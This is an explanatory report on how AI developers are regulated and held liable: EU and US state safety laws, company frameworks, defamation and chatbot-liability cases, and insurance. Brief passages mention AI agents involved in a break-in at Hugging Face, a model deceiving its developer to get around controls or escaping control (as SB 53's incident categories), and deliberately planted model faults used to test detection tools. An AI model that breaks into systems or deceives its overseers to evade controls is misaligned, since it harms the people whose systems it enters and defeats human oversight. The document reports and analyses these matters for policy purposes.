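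AI agents could help a small team search millions of records, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that people have to check the agents' work carefully. A team could hide known incidents in the records to see how many its agents find. If the agents miss three out of ten, the team shouldn't treat a search that finds no incidents as proof that none happened.

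## What do laws and technical standards require?

Laws in the European Union and California require large AI developers to assess severe risks and explain how they manage them. New York and Illinois will soon do the same. These laws mostly require companies to write their own safety rules and follow them. None of them limits how often a general-purpose model may give false answers or specifies how well its developer must understand the model.

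### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard sets out how an organisation should manage a risk, while a performance standard limits the result. A rule that a water company must write a safety plan, test its wells and keep records is a process standard. The American limit of 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre of drinking water is a performance standard. A company could follow its plan perfectly and still supply unsafe water, but anyone who can get a sample tested can check whether the water meets the arsenic limit.

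The AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known American guide for AI, is a process standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published it for voluntary use in January 2023. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company building a medical chatbot would put someone in charge of risk, work out whom a wrong answer could hurt, measure the errors and decide what to do about them. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the company can choose what error rate to accept. A 2024 supplement covers hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation, and suggests steps such as checking a model's citations, but it also sets no limit on errors.

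ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is also a process standard, but a company can hire an accredited firm to certify that it complies. The standard requires an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. The certificate covers this management system, not the models, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its Claude Fable 5.1 still gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions in the factual test described earlier.

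Process standards can still do some good. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that they suit industries in which companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the harm, which fairly describes AI. Lori Bennear's 2007 study of about 31,000 American factories found that those in states requiring them to write their own pollution-prevention plans cut their toxic releases more than the others did. But Bennear could detect the improvement only because federal law also required factories to report their releases, and AI developers publish no comparable figure for how often their models misbehave.

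### What a limit on false answers would have to measure

A performance standard for hallucination is easiest to imagine for one narrow use. Suppose a regulator wanted to limit errors in a model that helps pharmacists check doses. It would have to settle several things:

- **What counts as false.** A dose might be right for an adult and dangerous for a child.
- **Which questions to ask.** They should be a fair sample of what pharmacists ask, and the developer should not see them beforehand.
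- **What to do about refusals.** The standard would also need a minimum share of questions answered, or a model could pass by declining them all.
- **Which system to test.** The same model may do better with a drug database than without one.
- **How many errors to allow.** This depends on what happens after an error, such as whether a pharmacist checks the answer.

A competent regulator could do all of this. If the limit were one wrong answer in 100, 300 representative questions answered without an error would show with 95% confidence that the model met it. A general-purpose model is much harder to regulate this way, because nobody can sample all its future uses and because quiz questions and prescriptions need different error limits.

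China already uses numerical limits for chatbots, mainly to control content. Developers use a 2024 technical document in the safety assessment before a public launch. It requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The list of unacceptable content starts with political subversion, but for sensitive services such as medical information it also includes serious inaccuracy. Using both refusal limits is sensible because it stops developers from passing with a model that refuses every question. The 90% threshold works as a rule because the authorities decide what is acceptable, but that doesn't make it a safe level for medical advice.

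A numerical limit also needs a clear scope. In August 2025, xAI committed not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise treat as true. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, and it scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

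Interpretability doesn't yet have a sensible unit that a standard could limit, since the share of activations that researchers can explain is a poor guide to safety. A more useful test might borrow from experiments in which researchers deliberately train models to misbehave. A standard could require a developer's tools to find, say, nine out of ten faults that someone else planted. But faults that arise naturally in training might look quite different from the planted ones.

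### Who the laws cover and what they demand

The table covers the main laws. The American thresholds count the computing operations used to train a model.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) | Technical documents and a public summary of training data; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
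| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |
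| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Much as in California, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to recognise them as expert verifiers | Meet the state's criteria and report every year | Loss of recognition | State to set criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Register, stay independent, disclose the limits of each audit | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |

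The EU law gives regulators the most power. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. California and Illinois officials can ask a court for a fine, but SB 53 and SB 315 don't let them stop a release because a model is dangerous. Companies can show that they comply with the EU law's binding duties by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code and Meta refused, but a company that refuses must still meet the duties another way.

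The fines also differ greatly. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so the Californian maximum for one violation equals roughly 12 minutes of revenue. In Europe, 3% of those nine months' revenue alone would be about $1 billion. A Californian case could involve several violations and considerable bad publicity, but the fine itself is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

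AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including their capability thresholds, their use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that only the state's attorney general enforces the penalties.

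SB 53 requires developers to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone in certain ways, if a catastrophe occurs, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused no known damage near the law's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI would therefore have to report it only if the agents' conduct met the last condition, which lawyers could dispute. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to warn a company whose systems its model has broken into. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that the law should require prompt written notice to the victims in such cases.

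#### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois copied most of California's law and added independent verification, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls a significant new requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the law. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

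The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and it bars an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. That might exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic because the two have a joint business group, though the act doesn't define a financial interest.

California has left AI audits voluntary and focused on who performs them. Under SB 813, the state will recognise organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers do not have to hire one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The first version of the proposal would have given a developer a legal defence if a recognised body had certified its model. Legislators weakened this provision and then removed it, so an audit is now only one piece of evidence a court may consider.

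AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company during the previous year. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess. The final law forbids auditors from taking a job with the company only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterward still has a reason to be lenient. An earlier draft would have forbidden this for a year after the audit.

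#### New York's weakened law

New York's law was originally stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text follows California's approach. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the agreed changes also lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could matter more than the penalties because the state will have staff whose job is to read what companies file.

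### Following rules the company wrote itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet this requirement. The document is the company's official framework in California and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI is also keeping its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

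OpenAI's legal document sets out three tiers of ability for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. Tiers 2 and 3 for hacking closely match the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. But the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical even while OpenAI is still developing it, whereas the legal document attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but doesn't state what level is acceptable. OpenAI also relies on its own "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

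Suppose OpenAI released a Tier 3 hacking model without recording why it considered the risk acceptable. California's attorney general could seek a fine, because OpenAI promises in the framework to document its reasons. If OpenAI had recorded a poor reason, the attorney general would have a much harder case, because there would be no stated level of risk to judge that reason against.

SB 53 adds to a voluntary promise by preventing OpenAI from keeping its framework secret or abandoning it without telling anyone. It also bans OpenAI from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in statements about the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI materially changes the framework that SB 53 requires, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the justification to be sound. Read literally, the law also lets OpenAI loosen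 a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later.

European law has also changed the content. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so the topic is back in the legal document. The Code also calls for measurable tiers for each risk, in a passage that METR quotes. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it, which appears to fall short. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek outside experts' views, whereas the Code calls for an independent evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission has been able to press OpenAI on both points since August.

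Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, argues that laws of this kind encourage companies to make weak legal commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says this framework defines tiers of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. A lawyer would probably advise any company to do the same, since a precise promise is easier to break. Weak frameworks will also limit Illinois auditors, who from 2028 will check whether a company follows its framework and meets the law's other duties, but not whether its thresholds are sensible.

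Unclear wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated its cybersecurity capability as High. Critics said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No outside body was responsible for settling the question before the release.

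### What the laws do about ordinary false answers

The three state laws are almost entirely about catastrophes. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

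If a chatbot told thousands of patients the wrong dose of a common drug and 60 of them died over a year, the deaths would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk for two reasons. They happened in separate incidents, and a wrong answer to a medical question is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but not how often the model is wrong. If the company exaggerated the model's accuracy, other laws would have to deal with it.

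The EU comes closer. It defines systemic risk broadly enough to include widespread damage to public health, and its Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that could contribute to such a risk. A company still decides whether its model's errors are serious enough to count. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and require providers to declare how accurate the system is. Those rules did not yet apply in early December 2026, and they set no figure for "appropriate." But a customer could check a declared error rate, and none of the American laws offers that much.

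SB 813 might eventually help, because it refers to the risks of AI systems in general. A recognised verifier could specialise in checking medical chatbots, and hospitals could require its approval before buying one.

### No federal law yet

Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models by September 2026. Until then, the main federal debate had been over whether to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher points out that the White House didn't recommend replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

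In September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He said that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

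OpenAI wants states to adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect already set a national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. That standard is fragile because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the only remaining constraints on American companies would be their own promises and Europe's requirements.

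### Should the rules be binding?

Critics of binding rules often object that they will soon be out of date. The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing, so a dangerous model could soon fall below that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Company rules also age quickly. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework 16 months after the last major update, though it could do so without a legislative vote.

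Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detail is a strength because legislators cannot know what the best technical standards will be. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write such standards but doesn't think the companies should either. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of this arrangement for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to find ways of achieving them. SB 813 creates similar private bodies but doesn't set the outcomes or require anyone to use the bodies.

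The risk of becoming outdated is a good reason to keep test scores out of a statute. Duties to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and tell the truth would make sense whatever models can do in five years, so that risk is a weak argument against them.

The cost to small companies is a weaker objection to the American laws, because most of the duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its revenue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold mainly have to publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the computing threshold for the extra duties is a tenth as high and applies regardless of revenue.

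Some critics also suspect large companies of supporting rules that will protect them from competition, and they have some grounds. According to SB 53, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the law requires little new from them, while a growing rival has to build a compliance department. OpenAI says it wants to avoid entrenching incumbents and would exempt start-ups. The advantage is probably small at present, since a company that can afford to train a model large enough to be covered can also pay for compliance. It would grow if governments required licences, especially if established companies helped to write the conditions.

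Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, in support of binding rules. Karnofsky said the policy's strict thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept going. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the incentive would affect any company that judges its own test results, and SB 53 slightly strengthens it by adding a fine for failing to act on them. If an independent body used the same test for every company to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, much of the pressure would disappear.

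Whether American rules would help China catch up, as opponents argue, depends on the rule. SB 53 does not make a company wait for permission and lets it publish its report on the day of release, so the law can hardly make an American developer lose its lead. China also requires a safety assessment before many chatbots reach the public, although the assessment mainly concerns political content. A federal licence that took six months to obtain would be a much more serious disadvantage, and its supporters would need to show that the extra safety was worth the delay.

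## What legal effect do admissions and promises have?

When a company admits that its model makes things up, it warns users, who then find it harder to claim that the company misled them. The admission is also evidence that the company knew about the fault. Similarly, a shop's "wet floor" sign helps the shop against a customer who read it and ran anyway, but it is evidence against the shop if another customer came in by a different door and slipped.

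A warning under a chat window reaches the person typing but not a stranger whom the chatbot wrongly accuses of a crime, and few users will ever read the warnings in a prospectus. Courts therefore have to consider who saw the warning and who suffered the harm.

### A warning that helped OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious and worked out within 90 minutes that the suit made no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

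A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about false output and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The court decided that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the answer without checking it.

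Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. The court rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every mistake, however hard they had tried to prevent it, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, and he had none.

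As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. Knowing that a model sometimes makes errors is different from knowing that it has made a particular one. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination led the industry, and Walters did not challenge this.

The case was a poor test of warnings. The only person known to have read the answer didn't believe it, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss from it. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Goldman, a law professor, points out that if disclaimers always defeat a defamation claim, such suits have no future. He adds that judging OpenAI by industry practice favours OpenAI, because a company that large more or less sets the practice.

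### A chatbot's promise that Air Canada had to honour

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, customers could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

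In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

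An Air Canada employee had conceded by email that the chatbot used "misleading words", but this played no part in Rivers's reasoning. The case therefore shows that a business can be liable without an admission if a customer reasonably believes its chatbot and loses money, but not that an admission itself makes a company liable.

The decision is also a limited guide to large language models, because Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the reasoning would apply equally to an airline that uses a modern model, and under it the airline that deploys the chatbot is liable, whoever built it.

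### Suits against Google

People suing Google over its AI answers will have stronger cases than Walters had if they can prove two things he could not, that readers believed the answer and that it caused a financial loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers cancelled contracts after Google searches told them that the state's attorney general had sued it. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he lost a concert because Google's AI summary identified him as a sex offender, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

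#### The ruling in Munich

In Munich, two related publishing companies have already won an interim order against Google. When a user searched for one of them together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview described the company as known for dubious practices. The overview had confused the publishers with other businesses. None of the pages it linked to made that connection, and the main source it cited did not mention the publishers.

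Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, rejected this defence because the overview was a complete statement that gave no hint it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

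This exposes a weakness in relying on admissions. A company that tells a court nobody should believe its product's answers has to explain why it shows them above the search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that Google still repeated the argument in its response to the ruling, saying people can "dig deeper and verify".

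The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. German courts usually require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation on another website. The Munich court thought Google could check its own summary against the sources and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained in February.

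Some of the difference from the Georgia case comes from the law rather than from how the judges viewed warnings. Walters wanted damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault. The publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, which doesn't depend on fault, according to the official German text, LG München I (2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reports that Google said it would appeal.

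#### Robby Starbuck's suit in Delaware

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation. He says its AI products falsely stated that he had been accused of sexual assault and had a criminal record. Google doesn't claim that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

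Starbuck says that at least two people approached him about the false statements. He also relies on a Google chatbot's answer that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call the chatbot a habitual liar and then believe it when it helped his case. This is a good argument, but the judge could not settle it at that stage. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that Delaware lets a claim continue if the alleged facts are merely conceivable.

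Starbuck also wants to use the chatbot's answers as evidence of actual malice, a theory that Calvert (2026) examines in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The number of users should be easy to check against Google's logs. The chatbot's account of its maker's motives is much less reliable, because a model can generate a false confession as easily as a false book title. A complaint describing a particular falsehood, followed by the chatbot repeating it a month later, would be better evidence of what Google knew.

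### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A new EU directive will help people physically injured by software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes harm, the maker is liable even if it was not careless. Models already on the market by then generally stay under the 1985 rules, although a later substantial modification may bring one under the new rules.

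Suppose an AI agent that a family uses to organise its computer deletes all its photographs. The family would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. That could be impossible when even the developer cannot explain what the model did. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If the family presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results.
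2. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the family still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, it only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the loss, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The family doesn't have to explain how the model works. A company that can't explain its own model could therefore be at a disadvantage in court, because it might be unable to disprove a presumption.

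The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Walters, Moffatt or the Munich publishers.

The EU's new product liability directive may not cover bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault was in the information. The new directive covers software but also excludes information as such. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, courts will have to decide whether it matters more that the chatbot is software or that the harm came from information.

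#### Can a company use the science defence for a fault it has described?

A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the old directive, that this knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew. A developer therefore can't use the defence just because it failed to read the research.

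The legal effect is less clear when everyone knows about a type of fault but nobody can find every instance. Developers know that their models invent some answers, but not which ones. European courts have dealt with a similar problem in other products.

In 2001, the English High Court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some blood was infected, but at first had no test to show which bags. The judge, Michael Burton, ruled that the development risks defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the same approach in 1995 to mineral water bottles that exploded because of hairline cracks. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV that the tests of the time could not detect.

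The English and German approach fits the defence better, because the defence is meant to protect makers from liability for dangers that science has not yet revealed. A company that has described hallucination on television as a danger can hardly claim that science had not revealed it. The table applies this reasoning to AI.

| Fault | Example | Would the defence work? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and easy to find | A medical tool confuses milligrams with micrograms | No |
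| Known, but undetectable in each case | A medical tool invents one dose in 10,000 | Probably not, although courts have disagreed |
| Found after release | Researchers publish a phrase that makes an agent delete files, and the company leaves the agent unchanged | Not for later harm, if the company still controls the agent |
| Impossible for anyone to find | A model fails in a completely new way, with no earlier sign | Possibly, but countries can exclude the defence in some cases |

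A general admission is less damaging to the defence. Altman said that OpenAI had not solved alignment, but he didn't identify a defect that anyone could look for. OpenAI could argue that knowing undiscovered faults may exist is different from being able to discover one. An injured person would answer that the defect is the unreliability itself, which OpenAI had admitted. No court has decided which argument is right.

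The company's better argument would often be that its product is not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and after years of admissions, the public may have come to expect mistakes from a chatbot. But the directive's introductory text says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the argument should be stronger for a general chatbot that misstates a recipe than for a product sold to check medicines.

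### Broken promises under US deception law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

A voluntary promise can create a legal problem for the company that makes it. Zoom told users that its video calls had end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Zoom kept the keys that would let it listen. No law had required Zoom to offer end-to-end encryption, but it had claimed to do so. Zoom settled the case and agreed to improve its security.

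An AI company would take a similar risk if it told customers that it monitored all its agents when it monitored only half. The accord that six companies signed at the White House is harder to enforce this way, because missing the deadline to hire an auditor doesn't prove that a company was lying when it agreed to the date. The case would be much stronger if the company advertised itself as independently audited when it had no auditor.

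The Commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital might choose a model because an outsider had checked its safeguards, but someone who wants help with a birthday poem probably wouldn't. Vague promises to be responsible are close to ordinary advertising. A company can also usually withdraw a promise openly before breaking it. Deception law therefore works best on specific claims about what a company is doing now.

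The Commission has applied section 5 to claims about AI accuracy. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had found it to be 53% accurate. A developer that publicly admits its real error rate has protection against such a charge because it is not deceiving anyone about that rate.

The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Private individuals can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, although many states let them sue under similar laws. Enforcement depends on who runs the Commission. In December 2025 it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it thought the order burdened innovation.

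A Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have been the original reason. The Commission normally keeps its investigations confidential, and opening one doesn't mean it has found a violation.

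### Does liability reward silence?

Liability gives companies a reason to issue broad warnings and avoid specific knowledge. A warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" may help the company in court and reveals nothing new. An internal report showing that the chatbot gets children's medication doses wrong 3% of the time could be a claimant's best evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not run the test, or at least not record the result.

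However, staying silent gives a company only limited legal protection. A company can be negligent for failing to look for a fault that a reasonable company would have found. Under the EU directive, liability doesn't depend on what the company knew, and refusing to hand over evidence counts against it. A silent company also loses the protection that warnings gave OpenAI in Georgia.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began admitting its medical errors and offering compensation. A study published in 2010 found that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no control group, and claims may have been falling across the state anyway. But the health system did not face the large increase in claims that lawyers might have predicted.

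Duties to disclose reduce the advantage of silence, because a company can be penalized for hiding a fault. Securities law imposes such duties on companies that sell shares. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible security failures without revealing a flaw it had already found in the Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company may likewise mislead investors if it tells them its safeguards "could" fail when it knows they already have.

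But securities law protects investors, so it requires companies to disclose what matters to the share price. A fault that endangers a few hundred patients might not affect that price. The new state AI laws require some safety disclosures, but mostly about catastrophic risks.

Disclosure duties can also backfire if they cover only what a company has found, because a company can then comply by not looking for problems. A better rule would require certain tests and publication of the results. Lawmakers could also protect some reports from use in court. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof that a company was negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. A similar rule for safety reports made promptly would let a victim sue over the harm but not use the report as evidence against the company.

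### Harm that insurance may not cover

Liability discourages risk only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A company that considered only its own money would spend too little on prevention.

Insurance normally helps with this problem. An insurer can pay more than the company could because it collects premiums from other customers too, and it can charge less to companies with better safeguards. Insurance also gives companies a reason to disclose known faults, because an insurer may refuse to pay if a customer hid one when applying for cover. But a catastrophe might cost more than the whole industry could pay, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus.

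Insurers are cautious about smaller harms too. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI. If a business uses a chatbot to advise customers, its ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover a false answer. The business could buy special cover, but insurers have few past claims to base a price on. Many customers may also rely on the same model, so a faulty update could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

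The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. US law now requires each operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as is available. After a serious accident at any reactor, every operator must also contribute to a shared fund. In return, the law caps what operators owe. A similar fund would give AI companies a financial reason to watch one another's safety. But victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap, and the fund could only pay compensation after an accident.

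## Should a company hold back if its rivals do not?

A company that holds back alone can lower the risk from its own models, but it may do little about the risk from everyone else's. Each company also has a commercial reason to release first, even if all of them would prefer to wait. In 2026, AI companies cited this problem to justify their own weaker promises and to ask governments to slow the whole industry.

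### The case for holding back alone

A dangerous model can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and a company can at least prevent the harm its own models would do. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year and a careless rival has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about 4%. If the careful company stops, the risk falls to 3%, as long as the rival doesn't become more dangerous as a result.

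Restraint does less to prevent misuse, because a hacker who can't get one model can use another that is just as good. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, protects people only until someone offers a comparable model to everyone.

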